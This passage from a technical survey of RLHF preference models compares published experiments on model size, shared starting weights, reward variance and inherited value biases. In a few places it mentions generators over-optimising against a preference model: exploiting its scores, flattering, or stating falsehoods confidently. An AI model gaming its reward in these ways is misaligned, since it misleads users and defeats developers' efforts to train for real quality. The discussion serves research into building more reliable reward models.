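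A judge trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reasons, was over-optimised much sooner. Changing the judge's instructions without fine-tuning it was also less effective, and achieved at most about 35% of the possible gain. These results are encouraging about cost, but a language model supplied the expert judgements, so they don't show how well the method works with human experts.

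### Retraining without new labels

Lang and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of labelling by using the generator's own answers. In the more successful of their two methods, the generator writes ten answers to a prompt, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, the program treats an answer from it as preferred and an answer from outside it as rejected. Lang and colleagues retrain the preference model on these artificial comparisons and the original human ones, then use it to train a new generator, starting from the supervised model.

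They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With human labels and judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% with ordinary PPO to 57.4% with the method. With simulated labels and judges, it rose from 46.8% to 50.2%. The test had 805 prompts, so the gain with human judges could easily be chance, although the simulated win rate also rose on two smaller sets of prompts.

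The method might not stop serious overoptimisation, because it assumes that the answer a generator gives most often is the best one. If training has already taught the generator to flatter or to state falsehoods confidently, most of its ten answers will probably do the same, and the program will label that behaviour as preferred.

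## Must the preference model match the generator's architecture and size?

The preference model doesn't have to match the generator, although most early systems made the two similar. "The same architecture" can mean that two models have the same network design, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the same number of parameters or the same starting weights. It can also mean that they share parameters, so that one network does both jobs during training. The three OpenAI groups agreed on some of these choices and not on others:

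| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues (largest generator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | Same | Same | Same |
| Tokenizer | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of parameters | Same | Same | 6 billion against 175 billion |
| Starting weights | Same | Same | Different |
| Shared parameters during training | No | No | No |

The next section covers starting weights.

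### Different designs and tokenizers

The reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each finished answer, regardless of what kind of network produced it. This is why a rule-based checker can replace the preference model in maths training. *G-Core* (2025), which describes software for RLHF, notes that a generative judge can also replace it.

Mismatched pairs have worked since the early experiments. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small generator with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, using as its reward an Amazon review classifier with 6 layers and 512 numbers per token. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) paired different architectures. It used Longformers, which are built for reading long documents, as preference models, and its generators came from T5, a Google family of models with one part for reading and another for writing.

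A matching design is convenient mainly because PPO also needs a value network. If the preference model reads text from left to right like the generator, developers can copy it to start the value network, and the same code can train and run all four networks. A Longformer is less suitable because it reads in both directions. Its vector for a token in the middle of an answer depends on the tokens that follow, but a value network must make its prediction before those tokens exist.

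A different tokenizer causes a similar problem when the value network is copied from the preference model. To score an answer, the program can turn the generator's tokens back into text and split that text again with the preference model's tokenizer. It must also replace any special markers, such as those that separate the user's message from the answer, with the ones the preference model learned. But the value network makes a prediction after every token the generator writes. Suppose the generator writes "Canberra" as "Can" and "berra", while the preference model's tokenizer treats the word as one token. The copied value network then has no natural place to make the prediction that PPO needs after "Can".

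Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by using a separate T5 model as the value network. Developers with matching models sometimes do the same. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own PPO code with four other implementations, only one of which started the value network from the preference model. GRPO has no value network, so this reason for matching does not apply to it.

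### One network for both jobs

Ziegler and colleagues tried to go beyond matching by using a single network with two output layers, one for writing and one for scoring. They expected this to help for three reasons. Learning to write might make the network's scores more accurate. Scoring would improve along with writing, which might keep the generator from exploiting the scores. One pass through the network would serve both jobs, so the two could share most of the computation.

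*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes several attempts to share weights between the generator and the preference model. None worked, because there were at most 60,000 human labels but 2 million reinforcement learning episodes. For summaries, the generator was updated four times on each batch of 512 answers, or about 15,600 times in all, while one pass through 60,000 labels in batches of 32 gives only 1,875 updates. If training on labels had stopped after one pass, the remaining generator updates would have kept changing the weights that the scores depended on. Training on labels throughout would have taken more than eight passes, and the preference model overfitted when it saw the same labels repeatedly.

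A separate, frozen preference model avoids this problem, because updates to the generator can't alter its scores.

More recent work offers some theoretical support for sharing. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) studies symbolic planning with an actor that writes plans, a judge and an editor. It includes a proof about how much the actor's reward can rise without its plans becoming more correct. If the actor is a separate model, training can raise the reward this way by changing any of its weights. If the three roles share most of a network, the proof assumes that any change to the shared weights would affect the judge or the editor. It considers only changes that affect neither, so the actor can exploit the reward only through its own small output layer.

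The proof depends mostly on that restriction, which rules out updates that make the actor's plans worse and the judge more lenient. Such updates could happen in practice. The proof also covers only small changes to the weights, while reinforcement learning makes thousands of updates. The result shows how sharing could limit exploitation, but it doesn't solve the shortage of labels that stopped Ziegler and colleagues.

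Developers more often share parameters between the generator and the value network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a value output attached to the generator as a common choice in PPO. Labels are not scarce in this setup, because every episode provides training data for both jobs, but the two jobs can still interfere with each other. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025), sharing a network between the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward hurt performance. Freezing the shared layers during updates to the reward predictions fixed the problem. Those experiments used control tasks and a different learning algorithm, but the results are consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that a separate value network worked better for summaries.

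### A small preference model for a large generator

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT generators with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter preference model. The preference model was nearly five times the size of the smallest generator and about 3% the size of the largest. Using one preference model for all three made it easier to see how the generator's size affected the results.

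Ouyang and colleagues tried preference models with 175 billion parameters. These could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value network. They would also have greatly increased the computation PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models "led to equally strong PPO models". The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so a modest advantage for the larger preference models could have gone unnoticed.

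The saving in memory is easy to estimate. Ouyang and colleagues stored weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. A network in training also needs a 32-bit copy of its weights (4 bytes), the current gradients (about 2 bytes) and two running averages for the optimiser (about 8 bytes), or 16 bytes per parameter in total. Leaving aside the memory for processing text, the four networks need roughly:

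| Network | Bytes per parameter | All networks at 175 billion | Preference model and value network at 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 350 GB | 350 GB |
| Preference model | 2 | 350 GB | 12 GB |
| Value network | 16 | 2,800 GB | 96 GB |
| Total | | 6,300 GB | 3,258 GB |

The smaller networks cut the total by almost half, but nearly 90% of the saving comes from shrinking the value network. GRPO has no value network, so a small preference model would reduce its total by only about 10%. A large preference model is therefore much less of a burden with GRPO than with PPO.

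A smaller preference model also needs less computation to score answers. Reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 answers and limited prompts and answers to about 1,000 tokens each, so the preference model read at most about 512 million tokens. Reading that many tokens takes about 6 billion billion operations for a model with 6 billion parameters and 180 billion billion for one with 175 billion.

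The value network makes predictions and then trains on the same text, which takes about four times as many operations as scoring it. If the preference model and value network had been as large as the generator, together they would have doubled the operations needed for reinforcement learning, not counting the pretraining text. At 6 billion parameters, they added about 3%.

The saving in time is usually smaller, because the generator produces an answer one token at a time, while the preference model can process the finished answer in a single pass. In Ivison and colleagues' system, generating the answers took more than 95% of the training time.

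### What size adds to accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven preference models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, while each doubling of the training data raised it by 1.1 points. Doubling the size was therefore worth about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. A larger model can be the cheaper way to gain accuracy for a team that pays people to compare answers.

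The larger of their two main preference models was also better on tests unlike its training data:

| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with labellers about news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Preferring a summary that a labeller had improved with small edits | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Preferring the original to a version with people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | Not reported |

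Where a human figure was available, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already close to it. Continuing the trend to 175 billion parameters would add another 8 or 9 points of accuracy, but a gain that large is unlikely because labellers disagree with each other. Summaries of Reddit posts are also short and fairly easy to check, so a larger model might help more on harder tasks.

### A 70-billion-parameter preference model for a 13-billion-parameter generator

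Ivison and colleagues tested whether a larger preference model trains a better generator. Their generator was Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained preference models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on either about 61,000 comparisons from the GPT-4-labelled UltraFeedback dataset or a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons from six datasets.

They evaluated each preference model in three ways. RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, measures how often a model ranks two answers correctly. In a best-of-16 test, each preference model chose from the same 16 answers to every question. Finally, they used each one in PPO and tested the resulting generator on 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

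| Preference model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average of 11 tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Before PPO, the generator scored 46.0 on GSM8K and averaged 56.8. All four preference models improved it, but the larger UltraFeedback model raised the average by only 0.6 points more than the smaller one. Most of that difference came from maths, but the published averages imply that the score on Big Bench Hard, the other reasoning test, fell by about a point.

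The best-of-16 results are the clearest evidence that size helps. Every preference model chose from the same answers, so the results differed only because of those choices. The 70-billion-parameter models chose better answers on maths, other reasoning and one of the two coding tests, whichever dataset they were trained on.

The PPO results are harder to interpret because the runs differed in more than the size of the preference model. Ivison and colleagues set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.0325 for the larger preference models and 0.05 for the smaller ones, because they had found that a weaker penalty helped with the larger models but hurt with the smaller ones. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger preference models are harder to over-optimise. The comparison is reasonable for a developer who would tune β anyway, but some of the gain may come from being able to train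 the generator further, not from more accurate scores on the same answers.

The value network also started from the preference model, so the larger preference models presumably came with larger value networks. These could have improved training by predicting future reward better, even if the preference models' scores had been no more accurate. Pairing the 70-billion-parameter preference model with a 13-billion-parameter value network would separate the two effects.

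The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for the smaller UltraFeedback model in one table and 61.7 in another, though they describe the setup as the same. That 0.5 discrepancy is nearly as large as the larger model's gain of 0.6. Every GSM8K score they report is a whole or half percentage point, which is what a test of 200 questions would give. If they used 200 questions, the five-point gain in maths amounts to ten more correct answers.

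In a second experiment, with a generator built on Llama 3 8B, replacing an 8-billion-parameter preference model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8 and the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8. This agrees with the first result, which makes a small benefit from a larger preference model more likely, particularly for reasoning. Neither result suggests a large improvement across every kind of task.

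### When the more accurate preference model trains a worse generator

The 13-billion-parameter preference model trained on the mixture scored highest on RewardBench, but the generator trained against it had the lowest average of the four. One reason may be that RewardBench measures some abilities the generator already had. The mixture raised the preference model's RewardBench safety score from 52.2 to 85.9, but the generator scored 91.8 on safety tests before PPO, so it had little room to improve.

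More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues report that moderately accurate preference models gave the best results, ahead of the most accurate ones. They saved preference models at different points in training and used each version in PPO to train generators that answer factual questions. The preference models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The result held on all three measures and with three sizes of generator. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate versions cause the generator to overfit.

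Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself does harm. The preference models differed in how long they had trained, which affects the size and spread of their scores as well as their accuracy. The published settings list only one average and one standard deviation for rescaling the completeness scores. If the experiment used the same two values for every version, some versions gave a stronger reward than others relative to the KL penalty.

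The method of choosing the best generator also favours preference models of moderate accuracy. Generators were tested at regular intervals during many training runs, and the top performers were selected. More preference models can be in the middle of the accuracy range than at the top, so if results vary by chance, the best generator will often be one trained with a model from the middle. The published settings list a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the runs were repeated.

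Another weakness of the evaluation is that three other preference models, rather than people, scored the answers. Their accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, almost the same as those of the best preference models used in training. A generator could therefore have scored well by producing answers that these models overrated. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when the KL divergence passed 20, so some generators may have had less time to improve than others.

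Even so, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate preference models didn't necessarily produce stronger generators. Accuracy depends only on which answer in a fixed pair gets the higher score, not on the size of the gap, which affects how strongly PPO favours one answer over another. The pairs may also look nothing like the answers the generator writes later in training.

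The most useful way to choose between preference models is to train a generator with each and have people or reliable automatic checks assess the answers. Best-of-n sampling takes less compute and uses the generator's own answers, so it can serve as a first test. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, it ranked first the preference model that led to the best average after PPO, while RewardBench did not. But it ranked the other three in nearly the reverse order of their generators' averages, so it can't replace a full training run.

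### Can a small model judge a stronger one?

A small preference model can help train a much larger generator because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A person who can't write a good story can still tell which of two stories is better. InstructGPT is a good early example, since many of its prompts asked for a piece of writing.

Judging an answer is harder when it requires solving the problem. To tell which of two maths answers is correct, a preference model must work out the answer or find the mistake, and a small model may be unable to do either. It can then reward only features that often accompany correct answers, such as a clear layout. This would explain why Ivison and colleagues found that a larger preference model helped mainly in maths. However, that preference model was larger than their generator, and they didn't test one smaller than the generator.

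They also found that smaller preference models worked less well on unfamiliar prompts. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback preference model, the generator did worse at maths when trained on 20,000 prompts from other sources than when trained on UltraFeedback prompts. When the prompts were questions from GSM8K's training set, both 70-billion-parameter preference models produced large gains, and the best generator's score on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%.

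Ye and Benton's 2026 experiments, described in the previous section, show the problem in newer models. Their judge was a copy of the generator and so equally capable, but training on its scores achieved less than half of the possible gain. Results were worse for stories than for research plans, which suggests that creative writing isn't always easy to judge once a generator has learned to exploit the scores. The same judge did much better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's assessments, so its size hadn't held it back.

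Ivison and colleagues recommend a large preference model for the best results, but add that the 13-billion-parameter version does almost as well when computation is limited.

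## Should the preference model start from the generator's own weights?

A preference model of the same size and design as the generator can start from the generator's own checkpoint, from an earlier or later stage of the same training, from another descendant of the same pretrained model, or from an unrelated model. The most direct experiment suggests that PPO works better when the preference model comes from the generator's lineage, but the exact checkpoint does not seem to matter.

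### The case for a common start

A preference model that starts from the generator's weights also starts with the generator's knowledge. If the generator has learned that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 and the preference model hasn't, the preference model may score a confident wrong date as highly as the right one, and training then won't favor the right one. This is a reason to use a preference model with at least as much knowledge as the generator, but it doesn't have to start from the same weights.

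Another reason to start from the generator's weights is that supervised fine-tuning gives the generator a particular style, and a preference model that starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint has already learned to predict text in that style. It may detect small differences between such answers that another model would miss. However, it may also share the generator's factual errors.

The early systems followed this reasoning to different degrees:

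| System | Generator started from | Preference model started from |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 | The same GPT-2 weights |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Supervised summariser | The same supervised summariser |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks |
| Bai and colleagues | Pretrained model after context distillation | Pretrained model after training on website votes and edits |

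Ouyang and colleagues kept their starting point for the preference model mostly for historical reasons, and report similar results when they started it from plain GPT-3 or from a supervised model. Their largest generator, with 175 billion parameters, never shared weights with its 6-billion-parameter preference model, because OpenAI pretrained the two sizes of GPT-3 separately. InstructGPT is therefore early evidence that the generator and preference model can share a family and a training recipe without sharing weights.

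### Seventeen preference models and one generator

Malik and colleagues tested the question more directly by training the same generator separately with each of 17 of their preference models. The generator was Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They trained it using PPO with β at 0.05, on prompts from the Tülu 3 collection of comparisons, and averaged its results on nine tests. For each preference model, they report results for the best version of the generator saved during training.

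The preference models differed in their starting weights and in their training comparisons, which came from the Tülu 3 collection, a collection called Skywork, or both. Malik and colleagues also deliberately spoiled three of them by reversing labels. In a separate best-of-16 test, each preference model chose among answers that the untrained generator had written to questions from seven tests:

| Preference model started from | Training comparisons | Models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
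|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, or both | 7 | 49.8 to 67.9 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | Both | 2 | 64.8 to 68.7 | 51.7 to 52.4 | 59.8 to 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, or both | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

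The last two columns average different tests, so their figures are comparable only within a column.

The generator averaged 54.1 before PPO. A version that the Allen Institute trained on the Tülu comparisons by direct preference optimisation, without a separate preference model, averaged 60.3. All nine preference models in the first two rows brought the generator within a point of 60.3, although their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to almost 69. The best result, 60.7, came from a preference model that scored only 55.6. Once a preference model from the generator's lineage was reasonably accurate, more accuracy made no visible difference.

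The three preference models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but they raised the generator's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine. The generator averaged 54.5 after training against the most accurate of the three, and 54.2 after training against one of the spoiled models, which scored 21.9 on a benchmark where guessing gives about 25.

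Some of these runs differ only in the starting weights. Among preference models trained on both collections of comparisons for one epoch at the same learning rate, one that started from Tülu led to an average of 60.4, while two that started from Llama led to 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tülu comparisons alone, the averages were 59.5 and 60.3 when starting from Tülu and 56.4 when starting from Llama. Repeated runs with the same listed settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points, so a gap of three to six points is unlikely to be due to chance.

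### A shared ancestor was not enough

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so they share an architecture, parameter count, tokenizer and pretraining data. They differ only in post-training, which Meta did for the first and the Allen Institute did for the second. The preference model's post-training can therefore matter a great deal even when the pretraining is the same.

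The preference model did not have to start from the generator's exact starting checkpoint, though. Two of the nine successful preference models started from a later version of Tülu that had already been through reinforcement learning, and they worked about as well as the rest. A developer who trains in rounds could therefore start each new preference model from the latest generator, although Malik and colleagues tested only one round.

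### Good at choosing, poor for training

Across 113 preference models, the benchmark score and the best-of-16 average had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a straight line. The models that started from Llama did best at choosing among Tülu's answers, so whatever went wrong happened during reinforcement learning. This result also counts against the idea that a preference model needs the generator's weights to understand its style.

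This also limits the previous section's advice to use best-of-n sampling as a first test. Among the 17 preference models, the one with the highest best-of-16 average, 56.4, led to one of the three worst results after PPO. Another averaged only 48.0 but led to 60.2 after PPO. Best-of-n sampling may still help to compare preference models with the same starting weights, but here it would have led a developer to choose the wrong starting weights.

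Other benchmarks would have misled the developer in the same way. On the original RewardBench, the three models that started from Llama scored about 89, while the nine successful models scored between 76 and 86.

### How far the result reaches

Malik and colleagues used one generator, and every preference model had the same tokenizer because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. They therefore didn't test models from unrelated families in PPO. Only three runs used a different starting point, which was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each time. That model may be a poor match for this generator for reasons that wouldn't apply to other models.

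The settings could also have favoured one group. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the poorly performing models with β lowered to 0.0325 and found the same gap. That rules out a slightly too strong KL penalty as the cause. But if the Llama models' scores were more spread out than Tülu's, those runs would have needed a larger β instead.

The value network is another possible cause. Malik and colleagues followed Ivison and colleagues' PPO settings, so their value network may also have started as a copy of the preference model. If so, its poor predictions could explain some of the gap. Repeating the comparison with GRPO, which has no value network, would show whether they did.

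A mismatch in the training data also lowered scores somewhat. Preference models that started from Tülu but were trained only on Skywork comparisons led to averages of 57.0 and 58.5, and adding the Tülu comparisons raised the result to 60.4. Malik and colleagues attribute the loss to prompts, since the Skywork prompts differ from those used in PPO. However, the Tülu comparisons also include answers written by Tülu 3 8B SFT, so the Skywork models had less training on the generator's own answers. Less training on those answers can't explain the gap for the Llama models, because all three were trained on the Tülu comparisons.

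### When the scores are too close together

A preference model can rank answers correctly and still be of little use in reinforcement learning if it gives the generator's usual answers nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the generator's average score for that prompt:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score)²

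Reward variance is an average over answers the generator writes, so the same preference model can have high reward variance with one generator and low variance with another.

For example, suppose a parent asks for a good first instrument for a child, and "ukulele" and "recorder" are equally good answers. One preference model gives "ukulele" a score of 1 and everything else 0. Another gives "recorder" 1 and everything else 0. Generator A answers "ukulele" 10% of the time and "recorder" once in a million times, while generator B does the reverse. The reward variances are:

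| | Preference model that rewards "ukulele" | Preference model that rewards "recorder" |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| Generator B | 0.000001 | 0.09 |

To see the effect on training, suppose that the generator has one adjustable weight for each possible answer. A small first step changes the weight of answer y in proportion to

P(y) × (r(y) − average score)

For generator A, this is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, when the preference model rewards "ukulele". It is about 0.000001 when the preference model rewards "recorder", so the first step is 90,000 times smaller. For generator B, the preference model that rewards "recorder" is better. The two preference models are equally accurate, but which one is better depends on the generator.

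The paper proves more generally that, for language models, raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. The result applies to true quality as well as to the preference model's own score. It assumes that each update is calculated exactly and that steps are very small, whereas real training estimates updates from a sample of answers. The proof that different generators need different preference models also uses the simplified generator with one weight per answer.

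Low reward variance would fit Malik and colleagues' results. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, and the paper shows that a perfectly accurate preference model is always the best choice for it. A preference model that ranked Tülu's answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores would do well in best-of-n sampling and badly in PPO, as the Llama models did.

Overoptimisation could produce the same pattern. A developer could tell the two causes apart by tracking the preference model's score during PPO. The score rises a lot in overoptimisation but hardly rises if the variance is too low.

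### What happened with perfectly accurate scores

The paper's experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a larger preference model called ArmoRM standing in for human judgement. The researchers trained five preference models on ArmoRM's choices and varied how many of the comparisons used the generator's own answers. They also made a perfectly accurate preference model with low variance by taking ArmoRM's scores and pushing them closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on the same overall scale:

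| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on answers in the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% of prompts using the generator's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained with 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained with 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with scores pushed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

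The generator improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance scores than with the less accurate preference models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a preference model trained to imitate ArmoRM worked better than even ArmoRM's original scores. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the generator's quality levelled off sooner with the imitations and could fall.

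After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from very few rewards, and the researchers deliberately built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the results don't imply that accuracy usually does harm.

All five trained preference models started from the generator's supervised checkpoint, so the large differences in their reward variance came from their training comparisons. Labelling the generator's answers doubled the variance and improved accuracy on those answers, which suggests that the choice of comparisons can matter as much as the choice of starting weights. The preference models trained without the generator's answers tended to cause overoptimisation, despite the shared starting weights and their good accuracy on the public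 dataset.

### Why larger scores don't solve the problem

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100. This would be an easy remedy if developers could calculate each update exactly, but they estimate it from a sample of the generator's answers.

In the example above, generator A writes "recorder" once in a million answers, so with batches of 512, that answer appears in about one batch in 2,000. In the other batches, every answer scores 0, so multiplying the scores by 10 changes nothing. When the usual answers do have slightly different scores, multiplying enlarges the random part of the differences along with the useful part.

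In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the results reported in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* GRPO's rescaling of each group's scores has the same limitation. The paper suggests sampling more answers per prompt to estimate updates better, or training the preference model to leave wider gaps between good and bad answers.

### Mistakes that the generator can reach

A preference model's mistakes do damage only if the generator writes the answers they affect. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, use this idea to measure how well two models fit together, which they call seamlessness. For each prompt, they add up the answers that the preference model misjudges:

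expected misjudgement = Σ P(y | x) × ε(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the generator writes answer y, and ε(y) is the size of the preference model's error on y. If the preference model overrates an answer by 0.5 and the generator writes it 20% of the time, that answer adds 0.1. An answer overrated by 3 adds only 0.0003 if the generator writes it once in 10,000 times. A preference model with a few very large errors can therefore work well for a generator that rarely writes those answers and badly for one that writes them often.

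Measuring ε properly takes human judgement, so Lu and colleagues estimate it by giving the preference model pairs in which one answer is known to be worse. Depending on the version, the worse answer is either a good answer to a different but related question or a deliberately poor answer written by GPT-4. The size of the mistake is the amount by which the worse answer outscores the better one, or zero if it doesn't. When they used these estimates to remove troublesome prompts from reinforcement learning, performance improved by 4.5%.

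Their results also show that starting both models from the same pretrained model doesn't guarantee that the preference model will judge the generator's answers as people do. Both the generator and the preference model started from Llama 2 7B and learned to handle questions from Stack Exchange. The preference model did well on held-out comparisons from the dataset. But when people compared answers from two versions of the generator, their choices differed from the preference model's about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 35%.

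Some of that disagreement probably reflects differences between people. The experiment also didn't include a preference model built from a different starting model, so it can't show whether the shared starting model helped. It does show that a preference model can share the generator's starting model and be accurate on a dataset, but still judge the generator's answers poorly.

### Unrelated preference models that worked

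In an experiment with human voters, an unrelated preference model did better than one built on the generator's own base. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used nine public preference models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The generator wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each preference model chose the preferred answer, and a program drew the rejected answer from the other 15. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of the generator on each preference model's pairs.

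Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the results. Higher scores mean that a generator won more often:

| Preference model | Score of the trained generator | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
| None (original generator) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
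| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |

InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter preference model improved the generator even though it comes from a separate family of models, while Skywork's, built on Llama 3.1 8B, did not. The 28-point gap between the resulting generators means people would prefer the one trained with InternLM2 about 54% of the time. But InternLM2's larger preference model didn't improve the generator either, so being unrelated to the generator wasn't an advantage in itself. The preference models were also trained on different comparisons, which could easily matter more than which models they were built on.

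These results are consistent with Malik and colleagues'. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, each preference model only had to choose among answers that the generator wrote before training. This is much closer to best-of-n sampling, where Malik and colleagues' Llama models also did well, than to PPO, where the preference model must keep scoring answers as the generator changes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the full paper on the experiment, cautions that PPO may have different requirements for a preference model.

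*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* includes unrelated pairs of generator and preference model in its reinforcement learning experiments. It trains generators from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families against four public preference models built on Llama, Gemma and Tülu models. The most effective preference model varied by generator. None of the four belonged to the Pythia family, so the best one for a Pythia generator was an unrelated one. A preference model built on Gemma 2B had the highest reward variance with every generator, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to improve true quality as much.

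### Reusing the recipe instead of the weights

Malik and colleagues advise developers using PPO to take the comparisons and training settings behind the preference model with the highest benchmark score and apply them in their own setup, rather than download the model itself. For a generator like Tülu, that would mean training a new preference model from a Tülu checkpoint.

Training a new preference model adds little computation once the comparisons exist. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours per epoch to train an 8-billion-parameter preference model, while each PPO run occupied 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. Training the preference model for one epoch therefore adds about a twelfth to the computation of a single run.

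Developers who want a preference model of a different size can't copy the generator's weights. The nearest substitute is a model of the right size from the same family with the same fine-tuning. InstructGPT's preference model was fine-tuned differently from its generator and still worked. Malik and colleagues started all their preference models for PPO from 8-billion-parameter models, so their results don't show how closely the fine-tuning must match when the sizes differ.

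## What does the preference model inherit from the language model it is built on?

A preference model starts with everything its base language model learned in pretraining, and the comparisons it trains on determine only some of its scores. Labellers may compare thousands of recipes and summaries without ever choosing between an answer that praises freedom and one that praises love. The base model then largely determines which of those answers scores higher. Developers usually choose a base model for its accuracy, but the preference model also inherits its values and some of its mistakes.

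### The greatest thing ever, in one word

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these differences with one-word answers. They gave the preference model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score each token in the vocabulary as a complete answer, and sorted the tokens by score. Because the search covers every token instead of relying on what a generator writes, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

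In an earlier study, the group searched ten public preference models this way. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base language model explained about 27% of the variation in how differently the models ranked tokens.

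For a larger test, the researchers asked the ten models 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. Scoring every token for all 54 questions would have taken too much computation, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

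When asked for the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The two groups' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

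The difference is relative, because both groups of models scored communion words highly. The ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

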